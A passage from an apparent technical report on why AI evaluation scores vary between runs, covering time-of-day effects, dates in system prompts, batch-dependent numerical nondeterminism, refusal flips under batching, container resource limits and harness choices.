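| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | 3.3% |
| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | 3.9% |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | 3.3% |
| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | 3.0% |
| Total | 0.001392 | 20.3% |

Tschisgale and Wulff concluded that regular cycles explain about 20% of the variance in average performance. When they added the six waves together, the highest and lowest points of the combined curve were 0.139 apart, about 14% of the scale. A difference that large would exceed the score gap in most comparisons between current models.

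None of the cycles lasts 24 hours, the length one would expect if daily traffic were the cause. The paper explains this by a daily rhythm that changes shape over the week. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces waves of 21.0 and 28.0 hours. The first matches a peak exactly, and the second falls 2.9 hours short of the 30.9-hour peak, a gap the paper attributes to limited resolution.

The explanation of the 9.6-hour peak contains an arithmetic mistake. The paper attributes the peak to a twice-daily wave that changes over the week, and gives the expected periods as 10.6 and 9.2 hours. The wave's frequencies would be 2 + 1/7 and 2 − 1/7 cycles a day, which correspond to periods of 11.2 and 12.9 hours, neither of them close to 9.6.

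Tschisgale and Wulff do not claim to have shown that server load caused the cycles. They recommend spreading measurements evenly over at least a full week, with ten or more answers every hour, for a minimum of 1,680 answers per question.

### Could chance explain the 20%?

The paper's own figures are enough to test its main claim. The calculations that follow are not in the paper.

The analysis tested about 87 frequency bins, each at the 5% level. If the model's performance never changed, about four bins would still pass by chance. If the bins were independent, six or more would pass in 27% of such studies. They are not quite independent, because the method spreads each wave's power over neighboring bins, so chance passes tend to cluster. The 7.3-day and 5.5-day peaks are next to each other. Each bin that passed contributes 3 to 4% to the "explained" variance, so four chance passes would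 add up to about 14%. The swing of 0.139 comes from the same six waves, so it has the same weakness.

A second check compares the variance of ten-answer averages with that of single answers. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If nothing changed over time, the averages should have a tenth of the variance. A real cycle would make the variance of the averages larger than that, because all ten answers at a given time would move up or down together.

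```
variance of single answers             = 0.260²      = 0.0676
variance of averages if time is irrelevant = 0.0676 / 10 = 0.00676
observed variance of the averages      = 0.0829²     = 0.00687
variance needed for a 20% cycle        = 0.0676 / 8.2 = 0.0082
```

The last line follows from splitting V, the variance of the averages, into 0.8V from sampling noise and 0.2V from the cycle. A single answer has ten times the noise variance of an average of ten answers but the same cycle variance, so its total variance is 8V + 0.2V = 8.2V.

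The observed variance is about 2% above what sampling noise alone would produce. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute about 80% of the variance to sampling noise, but these figures imply about 98%. A variance estimated from 693 averages has a standard error of roughly 5%, or 0.0004. The observed value is therefore indistinguishable from the value expected with no time effect, and about three standard errors below the value that a 20% cycle requires.

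Noise can also account for a large gap between the best and worst hours of the week. The data include 56 combinations of weekday and hour, with about 125 answers in each. Each combination's average has a standard error of 0.023, so the best and worst averages would typically differ by about 0.11 even if the model never changed.

GPT-4o's performance may still have varied over time. A time effect with a standard deviation of up to about 3 points is compatible with the observed scatter and could easily reverse a close comparison. Ten answers to one question at each time point are too few to detect it. Tschisgale and Wulff have made their data and code public, so others can test whether answers from the same time point resemble each other more than answers from different times.

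Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities for the same snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on OpenAI's API, over the same months. They found no change between June and December 2025, which makes a lasting replacement of the model unlikely. But their method could not have found a daily cycle, because it compared 24-hour windows, each of which contains every hour of the day. If OpenAI had used a lighter model every afternoon, the averages for both windows would have shifted equally.

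### Hour and weekday in a larger audit

The study closest to a replication, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used many more questions and newer models. It compared the API and chat versions of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. As a side check, it tested whether the time of a request predicted a correct answer, using timestamps for 50,173 requests and adjusting for the question and the type of access.

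The hour of the day explained at most 0.11% of the variance in correctness for any of the seven systems, and the day of the week at most 0.04%. The researchers could score all but 71 of the study's 102,048 answers, so missing scores are very unlikely to have hidden an effect.

These percentages are not comparable with the 20% from the physics question, which is for averages of ten answers. As a share of the variance of single answers, the claimed cycle in GPT-4o would be 0.001392/0.0676, or about 2%. This is still almost twenty times the largest hour effect Wang and colleagues found.

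Hour effects that explain a small share of the variance can still be large enough to matter. For a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, 0.11% of the variance corresponds to hour effects with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Part of that 0.11% is chance, because fitting a separate level for each of 24 hours always explains a little noise. The audit therefore makes large hour effects unlikely for these systems, but a 1-point effect remains possible for GPT-5.3 Instant, which had the highest share.

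The audit also did not test the exact pattern that Tschisgale and Wulff propose, because Wang and colleagues estimated the effects of hour and weekday separately. If a model did better on Wednesday mornings and worse on Monday mornings, the two effects could cancel out in the hour estimate. Wang and colleagues describe their check as too coarse to rule out all hidden differences.

### The date in the system prompt

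Even when load is constant, scores can differ between days because some providers insert the current date into a hidden system prompt. The same request sent on two days is then in effect two different prompts. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on nine open-weight models by putting each date in 2024 in turn into the system prompt and changing nothing else. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date.

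On the multiple-choice tests, the gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points and reached 6.1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it averaged 7.8 points and reached 14.4. The researchers attribute the larger effect to the length of the answers, because when the date changes an early word, the rest of the reasoning changes and the final answer may too. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen3-Next ranked first when the prompt gave the date as June 26, but GPT-OSS (120B) ranked first when it gave June 27.

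These gaps are between the best and worst days of a year, so two arbitrary days will usually differ by much less. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, the standard deviation between dates was 0.78% of its average accuracy, or less than 0.8 percentage points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API on seven consecutive days in December 2025. They left their own system prompt empty, but the model still had access to the date. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, varied by up to 4 points between days. The researchers ran each of three benchmarks twice a day, and the two scores were identical in all 21 cases. This suggests that the date caused the variation. It is also weak evidence against an effect of load, because if load changed the model's answers, at least one pair of scores would probably have differed, unless the paired runs were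 always close together in time.

Running both arms on the same day does not remove the effect of the date in the prompt, because the same date can affect two models differently. Two models' accuracies were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would give. The date therefore acts as an interaction between period and arm. If the date effect has a standard deviation of 0.8 points for each model and the effects are independent, the effect on the difference between the models has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt template, or fixing it and reporting it. Evaluators can do this for models they run themselves. If a commercial endpoint inserts the date on the server, they can only spread both arms over several days.

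### What Anthropic has said about load

In September 2025, while Anthropic was fixing routing and hardware bugs in its Claude models, some users accused it of degrading the models to save money. Anthropic first replied that it never "intentionally" degrades quality because of demand or other factors (reproduced in Willison, 2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* later omitted "intentionally" and was more specific: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

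Segato (2026) mentions in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* that pass rates on coding tasks appear to fluctuate with the time of day. Segato had not measured this and called the evidence anecdotal, but thinks the likely cause is that API response times vary with traffic and incidents. The article is mainly about how much memory and processing power agents receive, but it also advises running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days.

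The two statements are compatible. Anthropic can serve the same model all day while an agent fails more often in the afternoon because slower replies use up its time. The company's promise also doesn't cover errors or rule out accidents in distributing traffic, such as the misrouting of August 2025. Segato adds that a provider can protect its own evaluations by reserving hardware for them, which outside evaluators cannot easily do. A developer's score and an outside tester's score for the same model may therefore differ partly because only the tester shared servers with other users.

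Evaluators can partly separate the effects of delay from a change in the model if the harness records the response time, errors and retries for every sample. Suppose an agent's pass rate falls from 60% to 55% at busy hours and the share of tasks that run out of time rises from 2% to 8%. Repeating the timed-out tasks with a longer limit would show how much of the drop comes from delay. If the pass rate returned to 60%, evaluators would have little reason to suspect that the model had changed.

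## How other requests on the server change an answer

An answer can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, even if the model, the request and the settings stay the same. This can happen even with the temperature set to zero, where evaluators often expect the same answer every time. That setting removes the deliberate randomness from the choice of tokens, but the probabilities can still differ slightly between runs, and occasionally a different token becomes the most likely.

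### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in September 2025, has an extreme example with three numbers:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1
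```

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10^20 at the computer's precision, so rounding removes it. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

A language model calculates its probabilities from a huge number of such sums. The server divides each sum among the GPU's many processors in a way that keeps them busy. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, one processor calculates a + b, another calculates c + d, and the server then adds the two results. If four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each processor to take whole requests, so one processor adds a, b, c and d one after another.

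Suppose the computer keeps only three digits and the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

```
request alone:           (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101
four requests together:  ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4             = 100
```

Three digits is not much of an exaggeration. The bfloat16 format, in which many models run, stores numbers a little less precisely than that.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes varying answers to changes in the set of requests on the server. This set changes with the load, and a user can neither see nor control it. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same answers. The lab disputes the common explanation that answers vary because processors finish in an unpredictable order. When it multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

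Other requests affect an answer only by changing how the server schedules and groups the additions, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). The answer can therefore depend on the number and length of those requests, but not on their content.

A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result regardless of the size of the server batch and the request's position in it. Most standard GPU programs for language models, known as kernels, are not batch-invariant.

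### From a near-tie to a different answer

At temperature zero, a rounding difference changes the text only if the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On one hardware and batch setup, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore wrote a different word, and the rest of its answer depended on that word.

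Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the most probable next token in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared 32,640 next-token predictions made on passages processed alone with the same predictions made in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In each case, the original top token had been at most about 1.05 times as probable as the runner-up. Processing the passages alone a second time changed nothing, so the batching must have caused the flips. Flips were rarer in more precise number formats. In a separate comparison, the model had 320 flips in bfloat16, 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in a 32-bit format.

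Such rare flips add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change would be:

```
1 − (1 − 0.0019)^10   =  2%  for an answer of 10 tokens
1 − (1 − 0.0019)^100  = 17%  for 100 tokens
1 − (1 − 0.0019)^500  = 61%  for 500 tokens
```

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

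Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again at six requests per second. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first differing token, most pairs had almost no further stretches of matching text.

### From different text to a different score

Answers with different wording often get the same score. For instance, both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. So finding out whether batching matters for an evaluation requires comparing scores.

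*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports several runs of the same prompt under heavy and varied server load. On short classification tasks, at most 0.7% to 1.5% of the marks differed between any two runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, up to 9.8% differed, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%, which is wide enough to reverse many comparisons. The larger differences on GSM8K agree with the calculation above, because the mathematics answers are much longer.

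Yuan and colleagues tested models on twelve setups that combined three batch sizes, two GPU types and two GPU counts. At temperature zero, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but only 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, these figures fell to 0 and 0.12 points. The 9.15-point figure is less alarming given that AIME has only 30 problems, since the share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.13 points. The setups also differed in hardware, so batch size accounts for only part of the variation.

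Raising the temperature doesn't remove the effect. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that running other prompts in the same batch noticeably changes the probabilities of tokens in the 10% to 90% range, where sampling is most uncertain. But evaluators who sample usually average over several answers, which reduces the variation from both batching and sampling. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of samples per AIME problem from 16 to 64, the standard deviation between setups fell from 1.7 to 0.4 points for the same reasoning model. With 32-bit arithmetic, it was 0.7 points at 64 samples, so any remaining effect of rounding was too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

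Earlier requests can change an answer, as can simultaneous ones. Many servers save their computation for a passage and reuse it when another request begins with the same text, a feature called prefix caching. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared answers with caching on and off for three models on five sets of 200 GSM8K questions, at temperature zero. The text changed in 34% to 47% of answers, but average accuracy changed by −0.1, 0.0 and +0.9 points, within the variation between the five sets. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of all answers went from right to wrong, and roughly as many went from wrong to right. Verma did not make the same comparison for batch size, so the effect of batch size on accuracy is less certain.

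### Four studies of refusals

Refusals deserve separate attention because a small change in the first words of a reply can determine whether the model refuses or complies. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) brings together four studies of whether server conditions change refusals, all at temperature zero. Each study compares replies to the same prompt under two or more server conditions and counts a flip when the reply's label changes.

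The first study covered 31,410 scored rows from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, mostly at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Labels changed in 0.51% of rows on safety prompts, such as harmful requests and jailbreaks, and in 0.14% of rows on capability questions. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 candidate label changes by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. In most of the others, the automatic scorer had mislabeled a reworded refusal. The corrected rate for safety prompts was about 0.16%, close to the rate for capability questions.

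The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so batching did not generally disturb safety more. Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and a model's safety training method did not predict its rate. The rate had a correlation of 0.91 with how often the model's text changed at all, so an evaluator can screen a model by comparing its raw text at two batch sizes, without grading anything.

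The third study tested whether the other requests in a batch affect an answer. It found no overall effect in 14,250 records, but it could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 points or more. That threshold is about thirty times the corrected flip rate from the first study, so the result rules out only a very large effect. The study could confirm a shared server batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 went toward unsafe answers.

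For the fourth study, Kadadekar took 55 rows that had flipped before and reran them on an H100 GPU. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, only 22 of the 55 flipped again. With batch-invariant kernels, none did, and the text stayed identical, character for character. This is strong evidence about the cause of these flips, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Kadadekar selected the rows for being unstable.

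These numbers may not carry over to the models that safety institutes test, because most of the models studied were very small. A single reviewer, Kadadekar, manually corrected the 0.51% figure to 0.16%, and the second and third studies had no such correction.

### When batching biases a comparison

It is tempting to conclude that an evaluator who ignores server batches will get a wrong comparison. That conclusion needs three premises:

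1. The size of the server batch changes some answers.
2. One arm systematically runs in larger server batches than the other.
3. The changed answers lean in one direction, for example toward refusal.

The first premise is well supported. If either of the other two is false, batching only adds noise. If the second is false, both arms gain and lose answers in the same way. If the third is false, the result holds even when one arm always runs in large batches and the other never does. An ordinary standard error already includes this noise, because the evaluator calculates it from item scores that reflect the flips.

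Some evidence supports the third premise. In Kadadekar's second study, 159 flips went from complying to refusing and 81 went the other way. If each flip were an independent coin toss, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million. But the flips were not independent, since many came from the same models and prompts, and an automatic scorer had labelled them. In the third study, the flips leaned the opposite way, toward unsafe answers. So flips may well lean one way for a particular model and test, but nobody can predict which way.

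Suppose an evaluator uses their own server to run 1,000 items in each of two arms. They send arm A's requests one at a time and arm B's 64 at once to save time, so the second premise is true by design. The table shows how far B's score could move as a result, for three flip rates reported above: the corrected rate for refusals, the rate for the most sensitive of the 15 models, and the highest rate for mathematics problems.

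| Answers that flip | No lean: standard deviation of the shift | Two-thirds flip one way: bias | All flip one way: bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.13 points | 0.05 points | 0.16 points |
| 2.39% | 0.49 points | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 9.8% | 0.99 points | 3.3 points | 9.8 points |

The second column is the square root of the flip rate divided by 1,000. The last column is an upper limit, since a score can't move by more than the share of answers that change.

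For most refusal tests, the bias from unequal concurrency should be far smaller than the 2-point standard error of a comparison with 1,000 items per arm. The risk is greater for long reasoning tasks. If 9.8% of answers flipped, with twice as many flipping in one direction as in the other, the bias would be 3.3 points, although no study has yet shown such an imbalance for mathematics. For AI agents, the delays and errors that come with high concurrency may well distort the comparison more than rounding does.

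Repeating the flawed comparison may not help. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced the same disturbance statistics and the same number of flips, apparently because the GPU software adds numbers in the same order for all three sizes. If arm B runs again at temperature zero in batches of the same shape, the same answers may flip again.

Evaluators can easily fix this on their own server by using the same concurrency for both arms or mixing their requests. A commercial endpoint is harder to control because other customers' requests fill up the server batches. Even if an evaluator sends one request at a time, each may be processed in a large batch, so the difference between A and B would probably be smaller than on a private server. But an evaluator who runs A at night and B at midday could unknowingly make the second premise true.

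If the arms are two different models, they never share a server batch, and the more popular model may always run in larger batches. This difference is acceptable when comparing the two services. To compare the weights, the evaluator would have to run both models under the same serving conditions, which is possible only when the weights are available.

### What deterministic serving costs

An evaluator who controls the server can use batch-invariant kernels, which prevent the load from changing an answer. It then doesn't matter whether the two arms had the same concurrency. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang serving program built on the kernels from Thinking Machines Lab. vLLM offers a similar mode.

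Deterministic inference is slower because the server can no longer choose the fastest way to divide each sum. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24% to 36% in SGLang's throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second. An evaluation would take about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in vLLM with larger models, which would make a run almost four times as long.

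These slowdowns also explain why a commercial provider might hesitate to offer a deterministic mode. Gond and colleagues had a server handle 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. In SGLang's deterministic mode, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the ordinary fast way and then rechecks them in groups of a fixed size. It keeps the tokens that match and regenerates the answer from the first one that doesn't. In the same test it reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

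CORUN, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the standard kernels and controls the shape of the batch. It processes each prompt separately, then generates all answers in a batch of fixed size, filling empty places with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The advantage disappears when few requests are active, because most of the computation then goes to dummy entries. With a single active request, CORUN was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the fixed size exceeded 64. It is therefore better suited to large evaluation runs than to harnesses that send one request at a time.

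A third option is to calculate in 32-bit numbers, which makes flips very rare but still possible. According to Yuan and colleagues, this takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Their variant, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation.

Deterministic serving makes answers repeatable, but not necessarily more representative. On the mathematics problems where an unchanged prompt scored between 61.0% and 64.3%, it would give the same score every time, but that score could lie anywhere in the range. Zhao and colleagues also promise identical answers only when the hardware, software, number format and division of the model among GPUs stay the same between runs.

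### Why a spot check can mislead

Before paying for deterministic serving, an evaluator might send a few prompts alone and then in a batch, and look for differences. A finding by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty shows how such a check can go wrong. They recorded how often batching changed the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens, even if the top token stayed the same. For one small model in bfloat16 on one type of GPU, the result depended on the exact length of the text and the size of the batch:

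| Length of text | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 320 tokens | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 384 tokens | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 512 tokens, this model was batch-invariant by accident at all three batch sizes. Checking only that length would wrongly suggest that the server was deterministic, because a batch of 8 changed the results for shorter prompts. The zeros depend on how one version of the GPU software handles certain shapes, so an update could change where they appear. They also come from processing whole passages at once. Generating an answer token by token involves other shapes, so a 512-token prompt doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

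A difference found in one check may not appear when the check is repeated. Verma ran one prompt alone and in several server batches on Qwen3-8B. The answer changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 identical prompts, but not in batches of 32 or 128. When Verma later repeated the series five times, the model gave the same answer throughout.

A useful check therefore covers many prompts, matches the planned evaluation's prompt lengths and concurrency, and lets the model write full answers. It should also run every prompt alone twice. If those two answers differ, something other than the evaluator's own batching caused the difference. This often happens on a commercial endpoint, because other customers' requests are in the batch both times.

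## Changes in graders, harnesses and test machines

An evaluator's setup can change between two runs even if the provider serves the same model. The evaluator may move the agents to larger machines, update the harness or replace a retired grader. Evaluators control these parts, so they can record each change and sometimes undo its effect afterwards.

### Memory on the test machine

A coding agent usually works in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and a limited share of memory and processing power. If the agent exceeds the memory limit, the system shuts the container down and the attempt fails.

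Anthropic noticed the effect of these limits when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark has 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands, and it specifies the memory and processors for each. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and shut it down as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's machines let containers exceed it briefly. At Anthropic, up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors.

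For *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The table shows the three settings for which the article reports error rates.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
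| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the specification, mainly prevented crashes from brief spikes in memory use. Scores barely changed, because most of the agents that crashed were not heading toward a correct solution. Above that level, errors fell by only 1.6 more points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Preventing those errors could explain at most 1.6 points of the rise. The agents were also solving tasks in new ways, for example by installing large software libraries or running tests that need a lot of memory.

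Part of the effect of resource limits therefore comes from the task itself. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install the standard Python data libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and can finish. Changing the limit can so reverse the ranking of two models, even if both always run on identical machines. The article recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher threshold at which the container is shut down, close enough together that scores at the two levels agree within noise.

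The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software repair tasks need less memory. Scores on 227 problems, with ten attempts each, were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The article gives no significance test for this gain. At a success rate of 70%, the standard error of an unpaired comparison would be about 1.4 points, so the gain alone is weak evidence, although scores rose with each increase in memory.

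Evaluators who run each setting only once could easily miss such effects or see effects that aren't there. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Leading models now rarely reach it, so slow replies from a busy server should seldom change a score.

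The name of a working folder can influence an agent. Microsoft (2026) tested whether agents would choose its Azure cloud service when the prompt named no provider. The agent chose Azure, but the path of its working folder contained the word "azure", which therefore appeared in every file path and error message, so Microsoft could not tell whether the agent would have chosen Azure anyway. In folders with names like "demo" or "test", agents skipped authentication and simplified their error handling. A harness that names each working folder after its arm could therefore confound the comparison.

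### Software and websites that change

Terminal-Bench 2.0 supplied ready-made containers so that every run would start with the same software. But the agents had internet access, and some outside resources that tasks relied on later changed. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported in May 2026 that these changes had affected nine of the 89 tasks. If arm A had run before the changes and arm B after them, B could have scored up to 10 percentage points lower, even with the same model, harness and containers.

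Version 2.1 fixed 28 tasks, including these nine and another eight that had too few resources. Scores rose for most of the agent and model combinations the team retested, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%. This gain reflects all the repairs, so it doesn't show how much the outside changes had lowered scores.

Changes to websites can also affect the grading of finished work. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. A judge model then checked the agents' claims against the current versions of the web pages they cited. When the researchers graded one stored set of answers three times, the average score fell from an initial 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days. Claims that had been correct, such as a price, no longer matched the page.

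Changes to the web pages are a more likely cause of the lower scores than the judge becoming stricter. When three agents repeated the tasks 30 days later and the judge graded the new answers promptly, their scores showed no systematic decline. An evaluator who graded arm A immediately and arm B a month late would lower B's score by about 7.6 points.

Repairing or removing outdated tasks can introduce another difference between runs. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 of them as outdated and tested all its models in the same period. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues that many of the 55 tasks that the company Browser Use had excluded as impossible were merely difficult. If an agent solves 70% of the remaining 588 tasks and 10% of the 55, it scores 65% on the full set and 70% on the reduced one. Both arms of a comparison therefore need the same task list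 as well as similar dates.

### Harness settings that reverse a ranking

A harness also determines how the model sees a question and how the program reads the answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how often such choices change which of two models scores higher. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks and varied four settings:

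- the prompt template (four versions)
- the rule for choosing tokens (always the most likely one, or random choice at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7)
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five)
- the scoring method (extracting an answer from the model's text, or comparing the probabilities it gives to fixed answers)

The probability method doesn't sample tokens, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 48 valid combinations. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark allows only the probability method, so it has only 12. With three models, the total is 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 results.

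For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the combinations in which each model was ahead. They divided the smaller count by the number of combinations:

```
reversal rate = min(combinations with A ahead, combinations with B ahead) / all combinations
```

A rate of 0% means the order never reverses, and 50% means each model leads half the time. The table shows the highest rate among the three pairs on each benchmark.

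| Benchmark | Subject | Highest reversal rate | With text scoring only | Orders of the three models found, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 48% | 36% | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 44% | 25% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | hate speech | 35% | 36% | 5 |
| XSTest | excessive refusal | 29% | 36% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 25% | – | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings, although one of the six rankings required the highest temperature. The two scoring methods measure somewhat different things, which explains part of the reversal rate on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but many reversals remain when the scoring method is fixed.

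These rates count reversals of any size. Each score comes from about 295 items and has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so nearly equal models can easily swap places. The models are also small, though Li and colleagues tested larger versions of Qwen and Yi in a few settings. With the larger Qwen, the range of XSTest scores shrank from 35 to 7 points, but the range of TruthfulQA scores grew from 49 to 63.

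*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) included models of up to 70 billion parameters and also found large effects. Across 26 settings, one model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions. The scoring method mattered more than the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. Four of the twelve models came first in at least one setting, but two of them did so only once, by margins of one and three questions.

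Settings like these confound a comparison if they differ between its arms, which can happen when someone updates the harness between runs. Li and colleagues had this problem with their own software. An early version shortened long prompts by cutting off the end, which removed the test question. The next version cut from the beginning instead and fixed several other errors. The update changed one score by 51 points. On average, it raised Yi's scores by 3.5 points and lowered Mistral's by 1.0, so the gap between them changed by 4.5 points.

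### The same benchmark in different software

Evaluation runs that share a benchmark name and settings can still be different tests. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three common evaluation packages. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On BBQ, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect.

For TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of complete answers, while Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM ranks the answers in a third format. Each package also drew its own 300 questions, but the difference between scores from two independent draws would have a standard error of only about 4 points, far too small to explain a 22-point gap. No fixed correction would work, because Inspect's score is 6 points above HELM's on TruthfulQA and 23 points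 below it on BBQ.

A change of harness can also have little effect. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect and compared five models on the same tasks under both. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria. METR converts success rates into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. With the move to Inspect, o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The uncertainty ranges are much wider than these changes, and METR attributes only a small share of the revisions in its estimates to the new harness.

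Sometimes the harness affects one model's score and not others'. *scBench-Long* (2026) tested five models on 21 long biology tasks, with three attempts per task in each of two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and PI. When a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, four of the models each solved as many tasks in Codex as in PI, but GPT-5.4 solved one in Codex and six in PI. GPT-5.5 solved six in each, so it looked much better than GPT-5.4 in Codex and no better in PI. With so few tasks, the result is only suggestive. When at least two attempts had to succeed, GPT-5.4 solved one task in Codex and none in PI.

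Messing estimated such model-specific effects from 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six harnesses. The effects had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If they are independent, the difference between two models' effects has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a smaller lead under one harness could easily disappear under another. On the leaderboard, the intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Once Messing included the variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

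### Replacing the grader

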